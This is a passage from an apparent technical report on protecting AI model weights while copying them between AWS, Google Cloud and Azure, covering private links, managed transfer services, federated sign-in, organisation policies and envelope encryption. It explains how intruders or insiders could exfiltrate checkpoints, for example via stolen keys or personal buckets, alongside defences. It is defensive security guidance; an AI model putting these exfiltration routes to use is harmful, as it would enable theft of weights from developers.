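The link improves security mainly by letting the developer use private storage endpoints. When the Google machine read S3 over the internet, the Google-side firewall had to stay open to S3, and an intruder could use that opening to send data out. With a private link, the developer can create an S3 interface endpoint, which has a private address inside the developer's Amazon VPC, and send the copy through it. The firewall can then block S3's public addresses, and an endpoint policy that names the developer's organisation can refuse uploads to an intruder's own bucket.

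Sending weights over the private link takes deliberate configuration. A program that uses S3's ordinary public hostname will normally still connect over the internet, even when the link is working. If the firewall blocks that path, the copy fails and someone notices, but if an old perimeter exception allows it, the copy may succeed and the team may wrongly believe the weights are travelling privately.

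Copying in the other direction, from an Amazon machine to a Google bucket, is more awkward. Google Cloud explains that by default only data inside a VPC crosses an interconnect, and a storage bucket is outside the VPC, so the Amazon machine needs a private endpoint for Google's services. Google Cloud's *Create a connection initiated from another CSP with VPC Network Peering* says that the basic way of joining the networks does not provide access to Google's services through such endpoints. An alternative using Network Connectivity Center, Google's hub for joining networks, can make these endpoints available to the other cloud. Having the Google machine fetch the file is often simpler.

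### Traffic that no perimeter checks

A link forwards packets according to their destination address, regardless of who is using a machine or which file the packets belong to. The perimeters don't cover a direct connection between two programs, because it is not a request to a cloud service.

Suppose an intruder controls a machine at Amazon that holds weights in memory to serve users, and also a badly protected test machine at Google. If the link connects the two networks, the intruder can copy the weights to the Google machine without triggering any perimeter rule. The intruder can then send them out through whichever cloud has the weaker outbound controls, whereas without the link the weights would have to get past Amazon's.

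The first defence is to announce only narrow routes across the link. For networks where Google creates the subnets automatically, Google Cloud suggests announcing a range of about 8.4 million addresses. AWS's demonstration used a range of 4,096. A developer that needs the link only for copying checkpoints can put its copy machines in a subnet of 16 addresses and announce only that subnet. On the AWS side, the simplest type of gateway automatically announces the VPC's whole range, so the copy machines should have their own VPC. Firewall rules in both clouds should repeat these limits in case someone later widens a route.

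Larger AWS customers join many VPCs through a hub, and AWS describes two options in its network design guide. A Transit Gateway serves one region and can keep separate route tables, so the copy VPC can have a route to Google while the VPCs that serve users have none. Cloud WAN connects regions worldwide, and machines in any of them can potentially use any link attached to the same gateway. AWS warns that its default of letting everything connect to everything may not meet a customer's security needs. For weights, a regional hub with one permitted route is easier to check.

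The hub can also send traffic through a firewall, either AWS's own or another company's. A firewall can restrict which machines connect, on which ports and often to which hostnames. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular file should cross. HTTPS hides the contents, and even if the firewall decrypts HTTPS, a checkpoint that the developer encrypted beforehand still looks like random bytes. An approved copy and a stolen one then differ only in source, destination, size and timing.

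### How long a checkpoint takes to cross

A 2-terabyte checkpoint is 16 trillion bits, so it takes 160 seconds to cross a 100 Gbps link at full speed. The speeds AWS offers in N. Virginia vary a lot by partner, according to *AWS Interconnect* (2026), in which the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod published the results of querying AWS's systems in September 2026.

| Link speed | Time for 2 terabytes | Offered as |
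|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 160 seconds | Fastest link to Oracle |
| 50 Gbps | 5 minutes 20 seconds | Fastest link to Google |
| 1 Gbps | 4.4 hours | Only speed to Azure during the preview |
| 500 Mbps | 8.9 hours | Free tier |

Google's documentation lists speeds up to 100 Gbps, but Classmethod could select at most 50 Gbps for a Google link. AWS marked the Google capacity as limited in all four regions that Classmethod checked. Microsoft says Azure links will reach 100 Gbps once they are generally available. Real copies run slower than these speeds because other traffic shares the link and storage may not supply data fast enough. AWS spreads each link's traffic over four connections, so a copy program generally has to open many connections at once to use the link's full speed.

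Even a 4.4-hour transfer is acceptable for a release that happens a few times a year. But a reinforcement learning run that sent the full 2 terabytes to another cloud every five minutes would need about 53 Gbps, slightly more than the fastest Google link that Classmethod found. The developer would have to compress the updates heavily or use several links.

A thief could copy the weights as quickly as the developer can. On a 100 Gbps link, the copy would finish before anyone could read an alert and respond. On the free tier it would take most of a working day, but AWS puts that tier's capacity at about 160 terabytes a month, enough for 80 copies of the checkpoint. A developer that uses the link only to copy releases could choose a slow one, much as Anthropic limits the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights. However, anyone with the `UpdateConnection` permission can raise the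 speed without rebuilding the link, so the service control policy should cover this action too.

Fast setup also makes it practical to delete the link between releases, so that no data can cross it in the meantime. The physical ports used in the older method take weeks to replace, so they tend to stay in place. But recreating the link for each release means that a person or automated system must regularly use the permission to create links, and that identity becomes a target. A developer could require two people to approve each use.

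AWS reports what percentage of a link's capacity is in use and lets customers set alarms on it. The metric is meant for spotting congestion, but it can also help detect theft. A link that carries only release copies should be almost idle between releases, so the alarm can be set to go off at a few per cent. On a link that is busy with training traffic, an intruder using 5% of a 50 Gbps link could copy the checkpoint in under two hours, and the change might look like normal variation. To catch this, the developer also needs records of which machines exchanged data and how much, such as the flow logs that both clouds can keep for their VPCs.

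## Managed copying: Google's Storage Transfer Service reading from Amazon S3

In the copies described so far, the developer ran the program that moved the checkpoint. Google's Storage Transfer Service can do the copying instead. The developer describes a job, including which S3 files to copy and which Google bucket to put them in, and Google's machines, called workers, carry it out. The developer then has no copying machine for an intruder to take over. But the requests to Amazon now come from machines that Google runs for all its customers, so Amazon's network tests can show that a request came from the service, but not which customer ordered the job.

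The workers decrypt the HTTPS traffic from S3, so Google can read the weights during the copy unless the developer encrypted the checkpoint beforehand. This matters less if the model will run on Google's chips anyway. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed whether it uses the service.

### One job from order to arrival

Each job uses two Google identities, according to Google Cloud's guide to permissions. The first belongs to the employee or program that requests the job, and needs the Storage Transfer User role or the more powerful Storage Transfer Admin role. The second is the service agent, an account that Google creates for the customer's project to do the copying.

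The employee names the S3 bucket and can limit the job to certain folders or to a list of files, called a manifest. They also choose a Google bucket, a network route and a schedule. Google Cloud's *Transfer from Amazon S3 to Cloud Storage* describes one-off and repeating schedules, and event-driven jobs, which copy each new file after it appears in S3. A one-off job with a manifest suits a release best, because an event-driven job would copy without further approval anything saved to the bucket, including a checkpoint that the developer never meant to release.

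Google's service then signs in to AWS and reads the files. Google Cloud's *Configure access to a source* lists the AWS permissions it needs:

| Permission | Purpose | When the job needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `s3:ListBucket` | See which files the bucket holds | Always |
| `s3:GetObject` | Read the current version of a file | Unless the manifest names versions |
| `s3:GetObjectVersion` | Read a particular version | If the manifest names versions |
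| `s3:DeleteObject` | Delete the original | If the job removes files after copying |

Google's instructions list a ready-made AWS policy, AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess, as one way to grant read access, but it covers every bucket in the AWS account. Google also provides a custom policy for a single bucket, and the developer can narrow that policy to the folder that holds the release. The manifest can't replace a narrow policy, because it is set for each job and whoever creates the next job can choose a different one.

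Finally, the service agent writes the files to the Google bucket, which may belong to a different project from the job. According to Google Cloud's *Configure access to a sink*, the agent needs to read files there only if the job has to check what the bucket already holds. If the job always overwrites, the agent doesn't need read access, and without it a later job running as the same agent can't copy the weights out of that bucket.

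The method Google describes as simplest for setting permissions undoes this precaution. A single command, `gcloud transfer authorize --add-missing`, makes the employee an owner of the project and gives the service agent administrator rights over storage.

The agent also serves every job in the project by default, so anyone who can create jobs there can move data into or out of any bucket the agent can use. Since May 2025 the developer has been able to replace the agent with separate service accounts. Google Cloud's *Delegate service agent permissions to a user-managed service account* explains that the developer can give each account access to particular buckets and let only chosen employees use it. People who copy logs or research data would then be unable to use the account for weights.

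### A stored key or a trusted role

Google's service can sign in to AWS with an access key, a pair of strings that works much like a user name and password. The employee can paste the key into the job or, better, keep it in Google's Secret Manager and give the job only the name of the secret. The key doesn't expire on its own, so anyone who copies it can use it until the developer cancels it.

The alternative is identity federation, the exchange of a Google token for short-lived AWS credentials, which leaves no stored key to steal. The developer creates an AWS role with a trust policy, which specifies who may take on the role. This one admits a single Google identity (the number is invented):

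```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": { "Federated": "accounts.google.com" },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "accounts.google.com:sub": "112233445566778899001"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The value after `sub` is the ID of the service agent in the developer's project. A job in any other project runs as a different agent with a different ID, so AWS refuses the sign-in. The `Federated` line restricts access much less, because accounts.google.com issues tokens for every Google customer. AWS has Google built in as an identity provider, so a role can trust it without the customer registering it first.

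Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* recounts that in 2023 several groups of researchers found companies' AWS roles that trusted GitHub without the `sub` condition, so any GitHub user could have assumed them.

If a job uses its own service account, the trust policy can name that account's ID, which limits the role to jobs that run as that account. But the developer controls this account, while Google controls the service agent. An employee with permission to issue tokens for the account could therefore sign in to the AWS role from a laptop without creating a job.

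The trust policy also protects only the role it belongs to. An employee who can create roles in the developer's AWS account could create another role that trusts the service agent of a personal Google project. A resource control policy can prevent this across the organisation. AWS publishes a sample policy that blocks all sign-ins through accounts.google.com and three other built-in providers. A developer that uses Storage Transfer Service with a role can't apply the sample unchanged, but it can write a version that blocks any Google token whose `sub` is not on a short allowlist.

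### Four routes between the clouds

The route decides what Amazon can check when the workers read from S3.

| Route | Where the request reaches S3 from | AWS network test that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | Address ranges that Google publishes for the service | Public address, which any customer's job would pass |
| Google-managed private network | Not documented | None to rely on without a trial copy |
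| Customer-managed interconnect | The developer's own VPC endpoint | VPC, endpoint and organisation |
| CloudFront | Addresses of Amazon's CloudFront | Public address, shared by all CloudFront customers |

By default, the data travels over the internet using HTTPS, and Amazon charges for data leaving its cloud. At its standard US price of about 9 cents per gigabyte, sending a 2-terabyte checkpoint costs about $180, so cost should matter little when choosing a route for a release.

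Google added its managed private network in May 2024. The customer ticks a box and pays Google a fee per gigabyte, and Amazon doesn't charge for internet transfer. Google Cloud's *Transfer over a Google-managed private network* describes the network as removing the risk of interception on the public internet. But all customers' jobs share the network's capacity, and Google warns that congestion slows large files more than small ones. Checkpoints usually consist of large files, so the developer can't be sure how long a copy will take on release day.

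Google also doesn't document which address or VPC Amazon records for these requests. If the requests pass through an endpoint in a VPC that Google owns at Amazon, Amazon will record no public address, and a rule that accepts only the developer's own endpoints will refuse them. The developer can find out by copying a harmless file and reading the entry in AWS CloudTrail. In any case, the network belongs to Google and carries other customers' jobs, so a rule that allows requests from it can't distinguish the developer's jobs from theirs.

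Since December 2025 the service has also worked over a customer's own interconnect. At Amazon, the developer creates a private S3 endpoint in its VPC. At Google, it sets up an internal load balancer, which takes connections at a private address and passes them over the interconnect to the endpoint. The developer then gives the service agent permission to use its Google Cloud network and names the load balancer in the transfer job. Google Cloud supports this only for jobs created through its API, not through the web console.

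The extra work gives Amazon much more to check. As with any copy over a private link, the request reaches S3 through the developer's own endpoint and needs no perimeter exception. Another Google customer's job can't take this route because its service agent has no permission on the developer's network, so even a stolen access key is of little use to that customer. If an employee forgets to name the load balancer, the job takes a different route and Amazon refuses the read, unless someone has left an exception open for Google's public addresses.

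The sign-in to AWS is a separate request, and Google's instructions send only the S3 traffic through the load balancer. AWS explains how to write a policy that requires all outside sign-ins to come through a VPC endpoint, and cautions that the strictest version also refuses sign-ins over the internet. That version would probably block the job before it read anything, unless the developer exempted the service agent.

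CloudFront is Amazon's network for delivering files to web users from nearby servers. Some customers send transfers through it because Amazon may charge less for data that leaves this way. Google Cloud's *Transfer from S3 via CloudFront* tells them to set the origin access to "Public", which means only that CloudFront gets no access of its own to the files. It forwards the workers' signed request, and S3 checks the signature as usual. However, S3 receives that request from CloudFront's addresses, and allowing those addresses admits requests that come through any customer's CloudFront set-up.

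Customers also have to turn caching off, because otherwise CloudFront could keep a copy of the weights and serve it to someone who never signed in. A saving of less than $180 per checkpoint doesn't justify that risk.

### What an address list identifies

Google began publishing the workers' IP address ranges in April 2023 so that customers who restrict S3 access by address could allow the service. It adds new ranges to a public file at least seven days before using them and recommends checking the file weekly. A developer that copies only a few times a year should update its list of allowed ranges before each copy, or the copy may fail.

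Any Google customer can run transfer jobs on the workers that use these IP ranges. Suppose the developer allows the ranges to reach its checkpoint bucket and gives the service an access key. A thief who steals the key can use it to create a transfer job in their own Google project, with their own bucket as the destination. Amazon accepts the requests because they come from an allowed range with a valid key. The developer's Google perimeter and organisation rules don't apply, because the job, its service agent and the destination all belong to the thief. If the developer hadn't made an exception for these ranges, its Amazon perimeter would have refused the key from anywhere outside the developer's networks.

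With a role and the narrow trust policy, this attack fails at sign-in. The address list then serves as a second check on anyone who copies the role's temporary credentials. An intruder also cannot paste those credentials into a transfer job, because temporary AWS credentials have three parts, including a session token, and the job settings that Google documents for keys accept only the two parts of a permanent key.

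AWS's advice on network perimeters says that expected networks can include those of trusted partners. That works well for a partner whose network carries only its own traffic. For Google's workers, the developer should allow the IP ranges only for the transfer role and only on a bucket that holds only releases. The developer can also use a service control policy to stop employees from creating access keys in accounts that hold weights.

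### Stopping a job to an outside bucket

A trusted role doesn't stop an employee who can create transfer jobs in the developer's own Google project from copying the weights out. The employee can create a bucket in a personal project, give the developer's service agent write access to it, and start a transfer from S3 to that bucket. Amazon can't check where the files will go, so only rules on the Google side can prevent this.

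Permission to update transfer jobs needs the same care as permission to create them, because an employee could use it to change the destination of an existing job. Google Cloud's *Permissions and roles* explains that the Storage Transfer User role can create and update jobs but not delete them, so that auditors keep a full record of past transfers. The record helps with an investigation but doesn't prevent the weights from being copied out.

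Since February 2026 administrators have also been able to restrict the contents of a job across a whole Google organisation. Google Cloud's *Custom organization policy constraints* lists the job settings that a rule can test, including the S3 bucket, the AWS role, the route and the destination. A rule that permits only this combination would block the employee's job:

```
resource.transferSpec.awsS3DataSource.bucketName == "release-checkpoints" &&
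resource.transferSpec.gcsDataSink.bucketName == "serving-weights"
```

No two buckets in Google Cloud share a name, so the second line identifies exactly one destination. Because the rule permits only one combination, it also blocks jobs that copy between Google buckets, which an employee could otherwise use to steal the weights after they arrive. Jobs for other data would need a separate project with its own rule. Google checks these rules when someone creates or changes a job, so the developer has to look for jobs that predate the rule itself.

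Google's sample rules need changes before they suit this purpose. One restricts the source to approved buckets but covers only Google buckets, not S3. Another requires every new job to log the files it copies but applies only when the job is created, so an employee could switch logging off afterward unless the developer extends the rule to updates.

A developer can add a further barrier by putting the transfer project and the destination bucket inside a Google service perimeter that protects both the storage service and the transfer service. The perimeter should then refuse a write to a personal bucket, because the write would cross it. Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls for cloud object storage transfers* also allows the transfer project to stay outside if the perimeter admits its service agent. This protects the bucket, but the perimeter does not restrict jobs that send S3 files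 elsewhere.

Another common Google policy limits the domains with which an organisation can share its resources. It doesn't stop this theft, because the bucket the employee shares is outside the developer's organisation. The policy does prevent someone from giving an outsider's service agent access to the developer's Google bucket.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's copying services

Amazon's counterpart is AWS DataSync. AWS (2025) announced in May that DataSync could copy directly between S3 and storage at Google, Microsoft and Oracle without software on the customer's machines. It works in both directions, whereas Storage Transfer Service writes only to Google buckets and to file systems. A developer copying from Amazon to Google can therefore have Google's service fetch the files or have DataSync send them.

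DataSync's sign-in is weaker because it relies on stored secrets. According to AWS's *Planning transfers to or from third-party cloud storage systems*, it reaches a Google bucket with an HMAC key, a secret that belongs to a Google service account. For Azure it uses a SAS token, a string that gives its holder access to particular storage, normally until a set date. DataSync keeps these secrets in AWS Secrets Manager. The guide describes no equivalent of a role that trusts one identity in the other cloud, so the developer should give the account behind an HMAC key access only to the destination bucket.

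An employee who can create DataSync tasks in an AWS account that holds weights could also copy them out by supplying a key to a personal Google bucket. AWS's resource test doesn't apply to the upload, because it is a request to Google. A service control policy can deny everyone except a release role the use of `datasync:CreateTask` and the actions that register outside storage, `datasync:CreateLocationObjectStorage` and `datasync:CreateLocationAzureBlob`. The developer should also control who can pass DataSync a role that reads the checkpoint bucket.

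Microsoft's closest equivalent is Azure Storage Mover, a managed service that copies from S3 into Azure and signs in through an AWS role. Microsoft's command-line program AzCopy can also copy from S3, using an access key. Although AzCopy runs on the customer's machine, Azure's storage servers fetch the files from S3. An AWS rule that allows only the customer's machine would therefore block the copy, and a rule that allows Azure's storage servers has the same weakness as the list of Google's workers.

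### Thefts that used copying tools

Thieves have already used managed copying services to steal data, though the known cases involve ordinary business data, not model weights. In October 2023, Microsoft reported that the criminal group Octo Tempest, also known as Scattered Spider, had sent victims' data to its own servers using Azure Data Factory, a Microsoft service that moves data on a schedule. Microsoft thought the group was trying to blend in with normal large-scale data work.

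In June 2024 Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported that the same group, which it calls UNC3944, had used the commercial synchronisation services Airbyte and Fivetran to copy victims' cloud data to storage the group controlled, including S3 buckets. The services needed little more than valid credentials and the location of the data. In August 2025 Microsoft described a ransomware group, Storm-0501, that took over a company's Azure accounts, copied data out with AzCopy and then deleted the originals.

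In all these cases the thieves used working credentials and legitimate software, so a defence that looks for malicious programs would have found little. A developer that copies weights a few times a year has an advantage over most companies because it can require someone to confirm every new transfer job, DataSync task or change of destination. Google's audit logs and CloudTrail record these actions when they happen in the developer's own accounts. If a thief instead uses a stolen AWS key to run the job from their own Google project, the developer's only record is the log of S3 reads, which shows the addresses of Google's workers.

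## A copy job the developer runs itself, with federated sign-in

A developer can also write its own copy program and run it on its own machines. The program can encrypt the checkpoint before sending it, and none of its requests come from workers that serve other customers. But the developer must again defend the machine that does the copying, and the program needs a way to sign in to the other cloud.

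Suppose the program runs on an Amazon machine, reads a checkpoint from S3 and writes it to a Google bucket called `serving-weights`. The read stays inside the developer's AWS perimeter and needs no exception. For the write, Google has to verify the program's identity. The program could use a stored Google key, or it could use identity federation and present a short-lived token signed by AWS. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed how its copy programs sign in.

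### From an AWS role to a Google bucket

AWS launched outbound identity federation, the feature that issues these tokens, in November 2025. An administrator turns it on for each AWS account, which then gets its own issuer URL, a web address that holds the public keys for verifying that account's tokens. In Google Cloud, an administrator creates a workload identity pool, which represents outside identities, and adds a provider that specifies which issuer to trust and what its tokens must contain.

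The sign-in then takes five steps:

1. The program runs under an AWS role, here called `checkpoint-release`, and asks AWS for a token. It names an audience, meaning the service that will receive the token, and a lifetime between 60 seconds and one hour. The default is five minutes.
2. AWS checks that the role may request tokens, records the request in CloudTrail and returns a signed token. The token contains facts called claims, such as the issuer, the audience, the role and the AWS organisation.
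3. The program sends the token to Google's Security Token Service. Google checks the signature against the keys at the issuer URL and confirms the issuer, the audience and the expiry time.
4. Google copies some of the claims into its own attributes, following a mapping that the administrator wrote. It also tests the token against the administrator's condition, if there is one.
5. Google returns its own short-lived credential, and the program uses it to write to the bucket.

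The copy job can write to the bucket only if someone has given that identity access. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with other identity providers* shows how to grant one outside identity a role on one bucket. The role in its example can read files, but a program that delivers checkpoints only needs to create them. If the role allows only that, a thief who stole the Google credential could not use it to download the weights. The thief could still upload a tampered checkpoint, so the serving software should compare each file's checksum with one that the developer recorded at Amazon.

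AWS offers two signing methods, RS256 and ES384, and recommends ES384. Google accepts only RS256 and ES256, so the program has to request RS256. One of AWS's sample policies permits only ES384, and a developer that copied it unchanged would block every sign-in to Google.

A program at Google that reads from S3 makes the opposite exchange and assumes an AWS role, as Storage Transfer Service does. Amazon then issues credentials that a machine in another cloud can use to read the weights. Sending the weights from Amazon is safer in this respect, because the role that reads them never has to work outside the developer's AWS networks.

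Microsoft's equivalent is a federated credential in Entra ID, its identity service. An administrator attaches it to a managed identity, an account that Azure maintains for a program, and enters the AWS issuer, the role and the audience. By default Entra accepts a token only if all three match exactly. The program then receives an Azure credential for writing to storage.

Copies that start at Azure need more care, which matters for OpenAI because Microsoft is its primary cloud partner. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with AWS or Azure VMs* tells customers to create an Entra application for which an Azure machine can request tokens. Other users and programs in the developer's Entra directory can request these tokens too, so the developer has to restrict access in Entra or set a condition in Google Cloud that limits which tokens it accepts.

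### What a thief could steal

A stored Google key is a file containing a secret that by default never expires. With federation, the program's configuration file specifies where to get a token and which Google provider to use, but it contains no secret, so a thief has to steal a credential the program obtains while it runs.

| What the thief copies | What it gives access to | How long it works | Where it works |
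|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Google key | The Google bucket | Until someone deletes the key | Anywhere, unless a Google perimeter restricts it |
| Token signed by AWS | A Google credential for the bucket | 60 seconds to one hour | Same |
| Google credential | The Google bucket | One hour by default if the program uses a service account | Same |
| The AWS role's credentials | The checkpoint in S3, and new tokens | Usually about six hours | Only on the developer's networks, if an AWS perimeter covers the role |

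The role's credentials are the most valuable of these, and they exist however the program signs in to Google. AWS's network test protects them and also covers requests for new tokens, because those requests go to AWS.

The lifetimes of the AWS session and the Google credential can add up. According to AWS's *GetWebIdentityToken*, a token cannot outlast the session that requested it, but Google sets the lifetime of its credential separately. A thief who requests a token in the last minute of a six-hour session and exchanges it at once could have access to the Google bucket for almost seven hours in total, even if AWS tokens are limited to 60 seconds.

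An hour is also long enough to copy weights, since a 2-terabyte checkpoint crosses a 10 Gbps connection in under half an hour. Short credential lifetimes help most against leaked keys that a thief finds days or months later, such as in an old backup or a code repository.

If the developer suspects a theft, turning off federation isn't enough. AWS's *DisableOutboundWebIdentityFederation* explains that tokens issued before the change remain valid. Disabling the provider at Google stops new exchanges, but credentials from earlier exchanges still work, according to documentation from Pulumi, which makes software for configuring clouds. The administrator should also remove the identity's permission on the bucket, which normally takes effect within minutes, and revoke the AWS role's active sessions.

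### Conditions that admit too many callers

Federation replaces a stored key, which the developer must keep secret, with a rule that the developer must write correctly. InfoQ's *Eliminating Long-Lived Credentials in GCP with Workload Identity Federation* calls the attribute condition the critical security gate. Google makes the condition optional, and if the administrator leaves it blank, Google accepts every valid token from the issuer. If the issuer is an AWS account, those tokens can come from any role in the account that is allowed to request them for this provider.

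The following settings show a loose and a narrow configuration for the same copy job. The account number and VPC are invented.

| Setting | Loose | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| AWS account | Shared by several teams | Used only for releases |
| Audience | `internal-apps` | The URL of this Google provider |
| Condition | `assertion.sub.startsWith("arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/")` | `assertion.sub == "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/checkpoint-release" && attribute.vpc == "vpc-0a1b2c3d"` |
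| Access to the bucket | Every identity in the pool can read and write | This role can create files |

The loose condition admits every role in the account, including one attached to a badly protected test machine. Google Cloud's guide for AWS machines has a similar example, which admits only roles but accepts any role in the account. Even a condition that names one role is too broad if several programs share that role, so the copy program should have its own role.

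The narrow condition also checks the machine's VPC, which the administrator has copied from a token claim into an attribute named `vpc`. AWS's *Understanding token claims* defines this claim as the VPC where AWS delivered the machine's role credentials, so the condition rejects the same role on a machine in another VPC. If a thief copies credentials from the right machine and uses them elsewhere, the claim stays the same, so only AWS's own network test can stop the request.

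A program can add its own labels, called request tags, to a token, and AWS signs them along with everything else. These claims are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear to be. A condition that requires the tag `environment=production` would admit any program that is allowed to add tags and sets that one. An administrator can use AWS policies to restrict which tags a program may send, but checking the role is simpler.

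If tokens for two services have the same audience, one service could use the token it receives to sign in to the other. Suppose the developer sets the audience to `internal-apps` in tokens for both Google and a monitoring company. The monitoring company, or an intruder there, could present its token to Google and sign in as the program. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using Workload Identity Federation* therefore recommends setting the audience to the workload identity pool provider's own URL, which is the default.

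One token can have up to ten audiences, and AWS's sample policies use `ForAnyValue:StringEquals`, which allows a request if any of them is on the approved list. A program could therefore obtain a token addressed to both Google and an unapproved service. `ForAllValues:StringEquals` requires every audience to be on the list.

Mappings can also give two identities the same name. One of Google's sample mappings for AWS keeps the role's name but drops the account number. If a pool trusts two AWS accounts, a role called `checkpoint-release` in the research account would then have the same access as the intended role in the other account. Google recommends using one provider per pool and mapping attributes that nobody can change or reuse. Anyone who can edit the mapping can change who has access, so few people should have that permission.

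### Rules for the whole organisation

An administrator can set limits above the level of a single copy job. At Google, Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints* lists these rules among others:

- `iam.managed.workloadIdentityPoolProviders` limits which outside issuers anyone in the organisation can trust.
- `iam.managed.workloadIdentityPoolAwsAccounts` limits which AWS accounts they can trust.
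- `iam.managed.disableServiceAccountKeyCreation` stops people from creating stored keys.

The first rule should contain the issuer URL of the release account and leave out AWS's general address, `sts.amazonaws.com`. That address belongs to an older sign-in method, in which Google asks AWS to identify the caller and AWS needs no configuration. AWS identifies any caller with a valid identity, even one whose policy forbids the request, so AWS administrators cannot restrict who uses the method. MongoDB (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that AWS never officially promoted it for signing in to outside services.

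A token can carry an approved issuer's name without coming from that issuer. Google lets an administrator upload the keys for verifying tokens instead of having Google fetch them from the issuer URL, so someone with permission to edit a provider might upload their own key and sign tokens in the trusted issuer's name. With SAML, another sign-in standard, whoever sets up the provider always supplies the keys, and Google Cloud's *Manage workload identity pools and providers* warns that restricting the issuer's name gives "only an illusion of security". The developer can reduce the risk by keeping all providers in one closely guarded project and forbidding new ones elsewhere.

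At Amazon, a service control policy can limit who requests tokens. The following rules, for accounts that hold weights, refuse every role except the copy program's and every audience except Google's provider:

```json
[
  {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "sts:GetWebIdentityToken",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "ArnNotEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/checkpoint-release"
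      }
    }
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "sts:GetWebIdentityToken",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "ForAnyValue:StringNotEquals": {
        "sts:IdentityTokenAudience": "URL_OF_GOOGLE_PROVIDER"
      }
    }
  }
]
```

The developer can also cap token lifetimes with `sts:DurationSeconds`. In accounts that never copy anything to another cloud, it can leave the feature off and deny everyone permission to turn it on.

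Some issuers, such as GitHub, use one address for all their customers, which led to the open roles that Wiz described. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* says that AWS now refuses to create a role that trusts a recognised issuer of this kind unless the role's trust policy checks specific claims. AWS applies this test only when someone creates a role or changes its trust policy, so the developer still has to look for older roles that lack these checks.

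### A breach through a trusted role

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a breach that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Malicious code in an update to Nx, a software build tool, stole a developer's GitHub token. An attack group used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment and get the credentials of an automated account. The group then used that account and the company's legitimate federation between GitHub and AWS to get temporary credentials for an AWS role.

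The role had far more permissions than it needed, including the ability to create other roles. The attackers used it to make themselves AWS administrators less than 72 hours after the first theft. They copied files from S3, shut down production machines and databases, and made the company's internal code repositories public. The company detected them three days after the initial compromise.

The attackers signed in to AWS without a stored key, using a token from a source that the company trusted. Limiting sign-ins to the company's own GitHub organisation would not have stopped them, since they were already inside it. Google Cloud blames the role's permissions and recommends that deployment accounts be unable to create roles. Following that advice for a copy program would prevent a takeover of the whole AWS account, but the program would still need access to the weights.

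Google Cloud also argues that a perimeter would have blocked the theft even with stolen credentials. This is plausible for the new administrator role, which nobody needed to use from outside the company's networks. It is less certain for the original role if the company's GitHub jobs ran on GitHub's machines, because the perimeter would have needed an exception for them.

### What an authorised program can still do

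Federation establishes which role requested access. An intruder who controls the copying machine can request a new token each time the old one expires, and every request will satisfy the narrow condition. The token can identify the machine and its VPC, but not the software running on the machine. Identifying the software requires attestation, a statement signed by the hardware.

The token also doesn't control where the program sends the file. An intruder can read the checkpoint with the AWS role and upload it to a personal Google bucket using a private Google key, which needs no AWS token. Filtering by hostname is less useful here than for uploads to S3, because Google's storage software normally connects to the same hostname for every bucket.

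The developer can reduce what an intruder would gain by limiting the role to one release folder, granting that access only while a copy is running, starting the machine from a fixed image that nobody can log in to, and deleting the machine afterwards. A firewall that decrypts the traffic could check the bucket's name, but whoever controlled the firewall could read any weights the program hadn't already encrypted.

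Logs can at least link a copy to a person. Google records which outside identity it admitted only if the developer turns on the relevant access logs, and that identity is usually a role that several people can use. In documentation for its China regions, AWS describes a newer option that puts the person or program behind the session in the token's subject field. Google's logs could then show who started the copy, but the provider at Google would need a different condition to accept these tokens because the subject would no longer be the role.

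## Encrypted checkpoints and keys released only to verified machines

Perimeters, private links and federated sign-in control requests and network paths, but an intruder who takes over an authorised copy program can still send the checkpoint elsewhere. If the developer encrypts the checkpoint on a separate machine before the copy program reads it, the stolen file is almost useless to the intruder. The encrypted file can travel by any route, including the public internet or Google's transfer workers, because the safety of the weights depends on the rules for releasing the key.

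### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption uses two keys. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a key-encryption key encrypts the data key. For a checkpoint that starts at Amazon, the steps are:

1. A machine at Amazon generates a random data key of 32 bytes.
2. It splits the checkpoint into pieces and encrypts each one with the data key. A cipher such as AES-GCM also gives each piece a tag that exposes any later change.
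3. It sends the data key to a key management service (KMS), which encrypts, or "wraps", it with the key-encryption key. That second key never leaves the service.
4. The machine stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted pieces and erases the plain one.
5. At the destination, a serving machine asks the service to unwrap the data key and then decrypts the pieces.

AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint needs at least 30 pieces. Smaller pieces let many machines load in parallel. Splitting the checkpoint into 64-megabyte pieces produces 31,250 of them, and their authentication tags add only 500 kilobytes in total. Each piece's tag should also cover its position number, or someone who controls the storage could swap two pieces unnoticed.

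Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that model weights are large enough to push an encryption key past its safe usage limit if a developer reuses the key too often. For AES-GCM with random starting values, the usual limit is about 4.3 billion operations per key. A training run that sent a full checkpoint every five minutes would use 9 million operations a day and take more than a year to reach the limit. Generating a new data key for each checkpoint avoids the problem with almost no overhead.

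Having two keys also makes it easy to change who has access, because the developer only has to rewrap 32 bytes. If each provider's copy has its own key-encryption key, the developer can delete that key when a contract ends, making any encrypted copies left on the provider's disks unreadable. Deleting the key does not protect weights still in a machine's memory or saved unencrypted.

Engineers should rearrange the weights for the destination's chips before encrypting them. Otherwise a machine at the destination has to hold the unencrypted weights while it converts them, and that machine needs the same protection as the ones that serve the model.

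### Where the key lives

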